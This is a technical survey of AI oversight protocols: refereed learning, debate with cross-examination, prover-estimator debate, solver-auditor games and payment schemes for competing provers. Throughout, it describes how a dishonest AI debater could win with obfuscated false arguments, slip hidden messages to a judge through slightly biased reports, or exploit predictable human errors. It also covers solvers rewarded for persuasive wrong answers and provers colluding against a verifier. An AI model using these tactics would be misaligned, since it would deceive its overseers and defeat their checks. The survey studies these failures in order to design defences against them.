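When two companies each want to sell a model, probably neither will be honest on principle. Canetti and colleagues remark informally, without a theorem, that the guarantees seem to hold even if both provers are strategic, as long as their goals are opposed. They suggest giving a prover a large reward if the learner adopts its proposal or if it exposes a contradiction in the other's reports, and a harsh penalty if it is caught cheating.

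The basic protocol needs one more check for this purpose. A strategic prover could tell the truth about the first disputed input and lie about later ones, after the learner has stopped listening to its rival. So at the end, the learner asks the rejected prover to name a false label in the adopted report, then checks that label directly. The rejected prover has an incentive to answer if it gains from exposing a lie. But if it does expose one, the learner has caught both provers lying and has no report it can trust, so the check works mainly as a deterrent. It deters lying only if the penalty exceeds the profit from selling the worse model and the companies don't agree to share that profit.

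As evidence, Canetti and colleagues cite Verde as an example of refereed delegation in commercial use. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* confirms that the company has deployed Verde in Judge, a product that verifies evaluations for a prediction market. But in their 2025 description of Verde, Arun and colleagues listed payments for trainers, both for the original work and for taking part in disputes, among the unsolved problems. Verde also settles disputes by repeating an exact calculation, so its use is weak evidence of how companies would behave if the truth came from experiments that sometimes give different results.

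For some claims, the verifier doesn't need an honest prover. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) consider a seller who wants to convince a buyer that a dataset differs from some reference data. The buyer secretly flips a coin to choose between the dataset and the reference, draws one item from it, and asks the seller which it came from. If the two are identical, the seller can only guess and is right half the time. If their total variation distance (a measure of difference from 0 to 1) is 0.8, a seller who knows the data well is right 90% of the time. A buyer who asks 20 times and requires at least 15 correct answers would accept the claim with probability 2% when the two are identical and 99% when the distance is 0.8.

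Canonne and colleagues extend this to two sellers who want to show that their datasets differ. Both may lie, and the buyer still needs only a constant number of samples. Checking that data match a given distribution takes more. To verify that all *k* possible values are equally likely, the buyer needs on the order of √*k* samples, however many sellers it questions. A proof that two models differ also doesn't show which one is closer to the truth.

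*Refereed Learning* contains no experiments. The count of one query is exact, but the paper doesn't measure what other resources the method uses on real models or test how companies with a stake in the result would report.

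## Debate with cross-examination: disputes that end in a human judgement

In refereed learning, the learner ends a dispute by finding one true label, for example by running an experiment. Many questions about an AI system's work have no such test. For instance, whether a contract clause is sound depends on the judgement of competent people. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using competing provers for these questions in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

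The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. A judge working alone can check answers to problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes the board games of Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. But optimal play can take exponential computation, which no real model could manage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

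### Human judgement as a step in a program

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of 40 laws a company has broken, and the company's records fill 600 pages. A careful lawyer could follow these instructions:

- For each law and each page, decide whether the page shows conduct that the law forbids.
- Report a violation of a law if at least one page shows one.

That takes 24,000 judgements, or 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. In the theory, the written instructions are a program and each judgement is a call to an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict the oracle's answers, because language models have learned a lot about human opinion. The debaters may lie about their predictions, and only the judge consults actual people.

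Competition is necessary because the best-known theorems about checking a single prover's long computation do not hold when the program can call an arbitrary oracle. Some methods do work with one prover, for restricted kinds of computation. If every judgement has one right answer, debate needs only three steps. Alice is the model that makes the claim, and Bob is its challenger.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step in the instructions.
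2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results on which it depends.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice loses if it is wrong and wins if it is right.

If Alice says that the company obeyed all 40 laws, Bob might name law 17 and page 412. The judge reads page 412 and ignores the other 599 pages. Bob's challenge fails if Alice is honest, because none of her steps is wrong. If she is dishonest, at least one step must be wrong, since correct steps would have led to the true answer. An honest Bob finds that step by working through the instructions himself. For a procedure with *T* steps, each debater does work proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge makes one human judgement, however large *T* is.

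The instructions must cover everything that matters. If some violations show up only when a lawyer compares two pages, the debaters have to consider 179,700 pairs of pages for each law, or about 7.2 million in all, though the judge would still check only one pair.

The protocol relies on *cross-examination*: the judge can read selected parts of the debate, and anyone can question separate copies of a debater. The copies can't communicate, so they have trouble keeping a lie consistent. Questioning a separate copy of a language model only requires running the model again without the earlier messages. For debates without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a halving search like the one in refereed delegation, and the judge's work then grows with the memory the procedure needs.

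### When people disagree about a step

Lawyers may disagree about page 412. A second protocol therefore treats each judgement as random, as if the judge picked a person from a population and asked for an opinion. At each step:

1. Alice reports the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier answers on which the step depends.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more.
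3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the debate records a yes for this step, and otherwise a no.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to challenge Alice's probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks a large sample of people the disputed question. Alice loses if the share who say yes differs from her probability by at least a set tolerance. Otherwise she wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer recorded at the last step is the verdict.

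For example, Alice might report a 10% probability that a lawyer would see a violation on page 412. The random number is 0.35, so the debate records a no. Bob expects 70% of lawyers to say yes, so he stops the debate. The judge finds that 68% do, and Alice loses. Neither debater can rig the random number, which combines a number from each of them. It is uniform as long as one debater picks uniformly and the other can't see that pick.

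Small lies are harder to deal with than large ones, because Alice could shift every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over thousands of steps the shifts might reverse the verdict. The theorem therefore applies only to procedures that are *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if two populations differ by at most δ in their probability of saying yes to any question, the probability of a final yes differs by less than *K*δ. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a survey's average barely moves if each person's probability of saying yes changes slightly, but a single answer can change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even.

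The theorem covers questions for which a correct run of the instructions outputs yes with probability above 2/3 if the true answer is yes, and below 1/3 if it is no. When the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. When the true answer is no, an honest Bob limits her chance of winning to at most 2/5. A majority vote over about 130 debates would raise the accuracy to 99%.

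The proof sets *d* = 150*K*. Shifts of less than 1/*d* at every step change the final probability by less than *K*/*d* = 1/150, so a dishonest Alice can't gain much from them. To gain more, she has to shift at least one step by more than 1/*d*, and Bob can win by challenging that step. For an honest Alice, the calculation starts at 2/3, subtracts 1/150 and allows twice for a 2% chance of sampling error, which leaves 63%. The researchers also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

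### What one dispute costs

The number of human judgements needed to settle a dispute is proportional to *K*² and doesn't depend on *T*, but it is very large in the published protocol. The protocol sets the tolerance at 1/(4*d*) and has the judge collect 192*d*² ln 100 answers.

| *K* | Tolerance, in percentage points | Human answers per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| 10 | 0.017 | 2 billion |
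| 600 | 0.0003 | 7 trillion |

The authors chose the constants to make the proof simple. Better constants would reduce the number of answers needed, but only to a limited extent, because even an ordinary opinion poll with a margin of error of 0.17 percentage points at 95% confidence needs about 350,000 answers. The honest debaters also need a lot of computation. With *K* = 1 and 24,000 steps, the proof has each of them simulate about 63 million answers per step, although a model that could state the probability directly would not need to.

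The last row of the table is the regulator's rule for a single law. Suppose no page shows a violation and every lawyer agrees. Raising the probability of a mistaken yes on each of 600 pages from 0 to 0.1% raises the probability of reporting a violation from 0 to 45%. *K* is therefore about 600, and the protocol saves effort only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

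Better instructions can fix much of this. Suppose each lawyer wrongly sees a violation on an innocent page 10% of the time, and the instructions require a majority vote of 15 lawyers on every page. The chance of a false violation is then about 2.0%. If each lawyer's error rate rises to 10.1%, that chance rises to 2.1%. The debaters have 15 times as many judgements to predict, but this requires only more computation.

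A human judge is needed only during training. When people later use the trained model, they trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The instructions also need not exist in advance. For example, a researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice could propose a plan for reviewing the studies, justify each step and carry it out. Checking the justification then becomes part of the procedure, and Bob can challenge any step of it. However, people must be able to check the whole argument, given enough time.

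### How few places the judge must read

The judge also has to find the disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort in a model without human judgements, where the question is a fixed yes-or-no function *f* of *n* input bits. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and the debate together, in a protocol where the honest debater can always force the right verdict. The debate can be any length.

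A *circuit* computes *f* by combining bits two at a time in simple operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts her work. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the gate's output and its two inputs. A circuit with *s* gates therefore gives

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

If *f* depends on all *n* input bits, DQC(*f*) is at least log₂ *n*, because the judge must be able to reach every one of those bits. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. Allowing the judge to choose positions at random and to err up to a third of the time reduces this lower limit by at most three bits.

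For one law in the regulator's case, 599 gates combine the 600 page results into a verdict. The judge reads ten bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and three bits to check it. Any protocol would require the judge to read at least ten bits.

By the main theorem, the functions with a DQC of at most a constant times log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra information that depends only on the length of the input. To prove that every function in this class has such a short check, the paper starts with an ordinary debate that a judge would need a long time to assess. Alice then also writes out the judge's calculation, Bob points to one step of it, and the real judge checks only that step.

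For an input of a million bits, around 20 queries is the lower limit, although the paper's conclusion says that this many are enough however complex the problem. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit. With a trillion gates, it is 43 bits, which is still tiny. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is a harder problem for practical use. The paper lists limited debaters and human judgements among its open questions.

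### Flaws that nobody can find

In the 2024 protocols, Alice must write out the whole argument so that an honest Bob can go through it step by step, but an argument may be far too long to write out. In *recursive* debate, Alice instead splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one, and so on until the judge can decide. This covers huge arguments quickly, but only if Bob knows which subclaim to pick.

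After experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* how debate fails because of the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can give an argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both can use a fast test to find out that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors with an ordinary computer. Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows one of these subclaims is false, but he has to guess which. After 300 such rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so Alice almost always wins with a false claim.

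*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate could make an AI system safe. Its argument requires, among other conditions, a protocol without this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers one. Bob only has to state how likely each subclaim is, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

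1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
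4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.
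6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the prime number example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't pick a subclaim for which 90% is a bad estimate, and on average she gains nothing.

### What the prover-estimator theorem requires

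An honest Alice needs subclaims she can answer correctly and an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the main claim's answer with probability at most ρε, however the changes are coordinated.

Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority requires changing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the majority always flips, so ρ = 4.

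Let *d* now be the number of times Alice splits a claim. The theorem has two parts:

- If the splits are ρ-stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, she has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. This holds for all but a small share of questions.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob limits her average payoff to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error η. He needs only moderately more computation than she does.

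If Alice answers only 90% of questions correctly, her average payoff is about 10% below what she could earn by answering them all correctly. Bob may get away with false estimates for a while, but because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, an honest Alice gains more when he is caught than she has lost.

Stability matters only for true claims. Suppose the company in the earlier example broke no law, and Alice argues this by repeatedly halving the 600 pages. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one page shows a violation and that it could be any of them. He puts the chance of finding it at 50% for each half, 25% for each quarter, and about 0.2% for a single page. When the judge finds no violation on that page, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.2 percentage points. This debate looks just like one about a real violation that neither side can find, so no protocol of this kind can reward Alice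 much when she is right without also rewarding her when she is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to be cautious, so an honest Alice loses if she can offer only an unstable argument.

The stability also determines how many debates training needs, which is on the order of ρ^*d*. Halving the pages each round gives ρ = 2 and takes ten rounds, so training needs about 1,000 debates, more than the number of pages. Redundant evidence greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose a claim holds whenever at least three of its six subclaims do. If all six are true, at least four must change to overturn the claim, so ρ = 6/4 = 1.5. Four rounds of such splits cover 1,296 final claims, but ρ^*d* is only about 5.

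Three limits remain. Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must be small. The guarantee is an average over questions, and the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. Most importantly, the proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers. Training would have to find him without them. (The theorem in its present form dates from July 2026, after three new co-authors corrected a mistake in the definition of stability.)

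In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. This seems fair for arguments like the page-by-page one, where the protocol avoids accepting false claims by giving up on true ones as well.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works, and say that the result doesn't refute the theory. A simpler explanation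 is that the models were too weak, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also included no obfuscated arguments.

### Winning with slightly biased reports

Even if honest play wins, a debater may be able to pursue another aim while winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this in the 2024 protocol with random judgements. In its example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to suggest that someone neglected the maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also receives a message about something outside the debate.

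In the model, Alice knows a hidden fact *Q*, which is either +1 or −1. At each step she estimates the probability honestly, then reports that estimate plus Δ*Q*, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Bob challenges her if her report differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is again 150*K*. Holland and colleagues measure the leak as the number of bits by which the debate reduces the judge's uncertainty about *Q*, which is the mutual information between *Q* and everything the judge sees.

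They prove that a bias below 1/(16*d*) hardly affects the result, provided that both debaters use large enough samples. If a correct run of the instructions says yes with probability 70%, the biased Alice wins between 68.8% and 71.3% of the time. The leak is at least proportional to

*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about *Q* in bits. This second result assumes that *Q* is uncertain enough to begin with and that every step's probability is between 1% and 99%.

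The leak is slow at first. With *K* = 1, the bias must stay below 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. For a debate of 24,000 steps, Δ²*T* is then at most 0.004, and it reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. But the formula is a lower bound for one simple strategy, and a debater who can also choose among equally valid arguments might reveal more. Holland and colleagues measure what the debate reveals, but do not test whether a human judge would notice or be influenced by it.

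A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average bias over the last *W* steps. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one with a constant bias of at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins with probability at most 1/150. Catching biases below 1/(16*d*) requires a window longer than 256 steps. With *K* = 1, a challenge over 256 steps would need about 11 billion human answers, so the remedy is impractical for now.

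### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

All these protocols end by asking people and treat their answer as the truth. Random disagreement among people does no harm if the instructions are stable, but systematic error can, because a debater who learns which questions people get wrong can steer the debate towards those questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as a major unsolved problem and cites a 2025 proposal by Irving.

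The proposal assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of questions. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's claim is false and depends on human mistakes, an honest Bob marks those questions and corrects the answers, but a dishonest Bob will use the same power to replace correct answers. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong. In the regulator's case, ε = 1% would let Bob rewrite 240 of the 24,000 judgements. He could then invent a violation of every law, so an honest Alice could never show that the company had obeyed any of them. An argument based on many independent pieces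 of evidence might still hold.

Bob's rule covers too many questions to write down, so a saved copy of Bob can serve as the rule. The copy decides whether to mark a question and is then reset so that it remembers nothing. To check that the copy stays within the limit, the verifier draws sample questions and counts how many it marks. If the limit is 1%, the copy should mark at most about three of 300 sample questions. A copy that marked 5% of questions would mark about 15.

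The assumption about errors depends on which questions are counted. One option is to count the questions people ordinarily face. People might be right on 99% of these, but skilled debaters could bring up only questions from the other 1%, and then the judge would be wrong every time. This option also gives a dishonest Bob too much freedom, because all the questions about one company are a tiny share of all legal questions. He could mark every one of them and block any argument about that company.

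The other choice is the set of questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. Researchers can observe these directly, but they would have to assume that people usually answer them correctly, however strange the questions are. This assumption is hard to check because the questions that most need debate have no known answers. A team of experts could spend much longer on a random sample and compare its conclusions with the judge's quick answers. This would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not errors that the experts share.

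There is a further gap when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. UK AISI's list includes the question of whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias, which would combine the two approaches.

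## A solver, an auditor and a judge: what makes the parties report honestly

The debate protocols need a challenger who checks the other side's argument for mistakes. If nearly every argument is sound, the challenger is rarely rewarded for checking and may stop.

Some blockchains already have this problem. An *optimistic rollup* processes transactions outside the main blockchain, posts the results there, and treats them as final unless someone disputes them within a set period, usually a week. As in refereed delegation, one honest validator can stop a false result. But *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that validators aren't paid for checking as long as every posted result is correct. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma, although in this report's terms the second reporter faces it. On Arbitrum, one of the two largest rollups, a validator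 must also lock up at least 3,600 ether, a cryptocurrency. *Looking for Attention* (2025) adds that a validator may stop checking because the proposer seems honest, or because it expects someone else to check. The paper suggests sending individual validators random tests to make sure they are paying attention.

### The solver-auditor game

Agarwal and colleagues analyse the same problem for two AI models, a solver trained to answer questions and an auditor trained to challenge the answers. The solver gets a reward of *r*_A unless an audit finds its answer false, in which case it gets *r*_M. It also gains Ω from a false answer, because ordinary training often rewards answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor loses *r*_audit for each audit and *r*_fp for challenging an honest answer, and gains *r*_catch for catching a false one.

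The table uses *r*_A = 1, *r*_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, *r*_catch = 1, *r*_audit = 0.2 and *r*_fp = 0.6.

| Answer | Audited? | Solver gets | Auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | no | 1 | 0 |
| False | no | 1.5 | 0 |
| Honest | yes | 1 | −0.8 |
| False | yes | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Let *p*_align be the share of honest answers and *p*_audit the share of answers audited. By answering honestly instead of falsely, the solver gains

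*p*_audit(*r*_A − *r*_M) − Ω.

By auditing an answer instead of letting it pass, the auditor gains

*r*_catch − *r*_audit − *p*_align(*r*_catch + *r*_fp).

Neither party can settle on one action. If the solver is always honest, the auditor loses 0.8 on every audit and stops. The solver then does better by lying, so the auditor starts again. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random, with probabilities that make both gains zero:

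*p*_align = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp) = 0.8/1.6 = 50%

*p*_audit = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M) = 0.5/2 = 25%

If the designer makes the penalty harsher, with *r*_M = −3, audits fall to 0.5/4 = 12.5% and honesty stays at 50%. Audits fall because fewer are needed to make lying unattractive. Honesty doesn't change because the auditor's own rewards haven't changed, so it still breaks even only when half of the answers are false. The harsher penalty leaves the designer worse off, because the share of answers that are both false and unaudited rises from 37.5% to about 44%.

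To get more honest answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. The share of false answers in equilibrium is (*r*_audit + *r*_fp) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp). Raising the auditor's reward per catch, *r*_catch, from 1 to 7.4 reduces this share to 10%, and raising it to 79.4 reduces it to 1%.

### Why the rewards have to change during training

Economists and political scientists call this the inspection game, and George Tsebelis drew the conclusion about penalties in 1990. Laboratory experiments support only part of that conclusion. According to Agarwal and colleagues, participants inspected less when penalties were higher, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

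Players who learn gradually may never reach the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle, with either every citizen or none committing crimes. Crime is then more likely to die out if penalties are high or barely above the gain from crime than if they are intermediate. If inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty has no effect, and crime that starts out rare becomes universal. This last case seems similar to scarce human oversight, but the results may not apply to two AI models trained on rewards, because the paper models imitation within a population.

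The designer wants a solver that is always honest and an auditor that rarely needs to act, but no fixed rewards make this an equilibrium if lying brings a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Models adjust slowly, so a controller that detects the auditor auditing less can raise the reward for catching lies before the solver exploits the change. They do not prove that this process converges.

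### Random review of unflagged answers

An auditor that never flags anything would hide every error from the designer. An appendix to the paper proposes a protocol to prevent this:

1. The solver submits an answer or abstains. Abstentions don't go to the judge.
2. The auditor reads the answer and flags it if it seems wrong.
3. Every flagged answer goes to the judge, who might be a human or a debate. Each unflagged answer goes to the judge with probability ρ. The protocol makes this random choice after the auditor has decided and hides it from both models.
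4. The rewards depend only on the flag and the verdict. If random review exposes an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward.

The judge now sees each wrong answer with probability at least ρ, whatever the auditor does. Random review also lets the designer estimate the system's performance. Flagged answers are not typical, so the designer gives each reviewed but unflagged answer a weight of 1/ρ. At ρ = 5%, one such answer counts as 20, which makes the estimate noisy. The estimate also relies on the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes affect it.

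Whether the solver has a reason to be honest depends on all three parties. Let *q*_M and *q*_A be the probabilities that a wrong and a right answer reach the judge. The judge condemns a share κ_tp of the wrong answers it sees and a share κ_fp of the right ones. With probability ε, an answer turns out the opposite of what the solver intended. By trying to answer correctly, the solver gains

(1 − 2ε)(*r*_A − *r*_M)(*q*_M κ_tp − *q*_A κ_fp) − Ω.

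For example, let ρ = ε = 5%, and let the judge condemn 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The other rewards are as in the first table.

| What the auditor flags | *q*_M | *q*_A | Solver's gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong answers, 5% of right ones | 81% | 9.75% | 0.79 |
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | −0.43 |
| No wrong answers, half of the right ones | 5% | 52.5% | −0.51 |

Random review alone is too weak here to keep the solver honest. With a silent auditor, the difference between *r*_A and *r*_M would have to be about 14 instead of 2. In the last row, no penalty is large enough because the judge rules against right answers more often than wrong ones, so a larger penalty discourages honesty further.

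The analysis covers the solver's incentives but not the auditor's. Agarwal and colleagues say that the equilibrium of the whole protocol still needs to be worked out. They solve a simpler game with a noisy judge, in which the auditor decides whether to challenge an answer without reading it and earns *r*_catch whenever the judge condemns the answer. With the judge above, a reward of more than about 5.1 per catch makes the auditor challenge everything, because it gains from the judge's mistakes. The solver is then always honest, but the judge has to rule on every answer. This limits the earlier remedy of raising the reward for each catch.

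Random review also does little to deter a lazy auditor when errors are rare. If 1% of answers are wrong and ρ = 5%, random review exposes a silent auditor only once in 2,000 answers. The economist David Rahman (2012) showed that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. Planting one known error in every 100 answers would test the auditor 20 times in 2,000 answers without using the judge, provided the auditor can't tell planted errors from real ones.

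### The experiments on code

Agarwal and colleagues tested changing rewards on programming tasks. The solver and auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor sees the task and the program, then either abstains or writes one test that a faulty program should fail. The benchmark's own tests determine whether the program is correct.

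Training had 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver and then 75 for the auditor. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring sets that had recently scored well or that it had seldom tried. The score was 1 for a correct program that the auditor didn't reject, 0.5 for a faulty program that the auditor caught, 0.1 if the solver abstained, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error.

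The researchers then tested each solver eight times on each of 200 new tasks. They call a submitted program a hallucination if it fails the benchmark's tests.

| Training method | Hallucinations, as a share of all attempts and abstentions |
|---|---|
| Start of training with changing rewards | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, each reward fixed at 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both trained, default rewards kept fixed | 59.8% |
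| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best of the three baselines. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, the hallucination rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% rate with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining. A solver can avoid errors trivially by abstaining on almost everything. One trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining hallucinated on only 1% of the held-out samples, but it abstained on 97.5%. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective. When forced to answer, it failed on 86% of the held-out tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench, it failed on 99% of the tasks it would have declined and 85% of all tasks. These figures imply that it declined roughly 29% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, and that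 about four in five of the programs it submitted were still wrong. It also solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1.

In the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that checking stopped being worthwhile once correct programs became common. That doesn't fit the held-out tasks, where about 60% of the samples were still faulty at the end. The reward settings suggest a simpler cause, since the auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for abstaining on a faulty program.

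Each main result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck. By the end, the controller rated all eight sets of rewards almost equally and placed the default set third, yet training with that set fixed throughout had failed, so the switching itself may help. A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post about the work by one of its four authors, suggested testing this directly by freezing the rewards after successful training and seeing whether the good behaviour lasts. Training also worked with an auditor of three billion parameters, less than half the size of the solver, which is encouraging for weak checkers.

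Programming is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can test every program quickly and almost without error. The experiment therefore didn't need to limit the judge's workload or handle wrong verdicts, and it did not try random review. For a legal opinion, each verdict might take a lawyer hours, and two lawyers might disagree. The same commenter objected that the approach presupposes a reliable way to check answers. The noisy-judge formulas partly address this, but they still require a judge who condemns wrong answers more often than right ones, and the experiments don't test the formulas.

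### Paying two provers to compute honestly

If the labels come from a program, payments can replace the assumption that one party is honest. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, propose the *Minimal Refereed Mechanism* for two provers who care only about profit:

1. The verifier gives both provers the same program.
2. Each prover runs it and privately commits to the output, the number of steps, and a hash of the whole computation.
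3. If the commitments match, the verifier pays both provers their computing cost plus a small profit, *b*.
4. If they differ, the verifier finds the first disputed step and checks it, as in refereed delegation. A prover who passes the checks receives a much larger payment, and one who fails receives nothing.

The larger payment is 2*b* plus twice the highest cost an honest prover could face, including the cost of a dispute. Suppose the computation costs $100, a dispute costs each prover at most $1, and *b* is $5. The verifier pays each prover $105 if they agree, and pays a sole winner 2 × $101 + $10 = $212.

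Two honest provers make $5 each. If they agree to submit the same invented result without running the program, they make $105 each. But a prover who breaks this agreement and runs the program makes at least $212 − $101 = $111, while the other gets nothing, so each has a reason to betray the other. Kong and colleagues prove that, with long enough hashes and a suitable *b*, both provers commit to the correct result in every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone). The verifier then only has to compare two short commitments.

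Constructing the hash multiplies each prover's work by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the program's memory. A verifier with many programs can nearly halve the total work by giving most of them to only one prover.

Honesty isn't always the most profitable response to a dishonest opponent. If Bob stops after a million steps and invents an output, Alice can win the dispute by running one step more than he did. The theorem rules this out as an equilibrium, but it assumes that both provers reason correctly about each other and can't make binding agreements. They can talk freely, but in the example betrayal earns only about $6 more than collusion, so a side contract with a $10 penalty for betrayal would be enough to keep them colluding.

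### When the two reporters collude

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows how such a side contract works and how a client can undermine it. The client hires two cloud companies, each of which pays a deposit. If their results match, the client pays both and returns the deposits. If the results differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. A company that cheated loses its deposit, and an honest one receives what remains of the cheater's deposit after the third party's fee. Dong and colleagues call this the *Prisoner's contract*. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the deposit exceeds the cost of the computation plus the fee.

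Suppose the computation costs $100, the client pays $110, the third party charges $250 and the deposit is $400. The companies can then sign a secret *Colluder's contract*, in which the ringleader pays the other company $20 and each puts up $550 that it loses if it breaks the agreement.

| What the follower does | Without the side contract | With the side contract |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest, like the ringleader | $10 | $10 (no collusion) |
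| Submits the agreed false result | $110 | $130 |
| Betrays the ringleader | $160 | −$390 |

The ringleader now profits from collusion too, making $90 instead of $10. A program on a blockchain can hold the money and enforce the contract, so the companies don't need a court willing to enforce an illegal agreement.

The client responds with a third agreement, the *Traitor's contract*. Under it, the client forgives the one company that reports the collusion, and rewards it if the other did cheat. The traitor still submits the agreed false result, so it keeps its side deposit, but the client now knows to call the third party. Each company expects the other to report any plot, so neither starts one. The client's contract also includes a penalty for invented accusations. Running each contract on the Ethereum network cost less than $1 in 2017.

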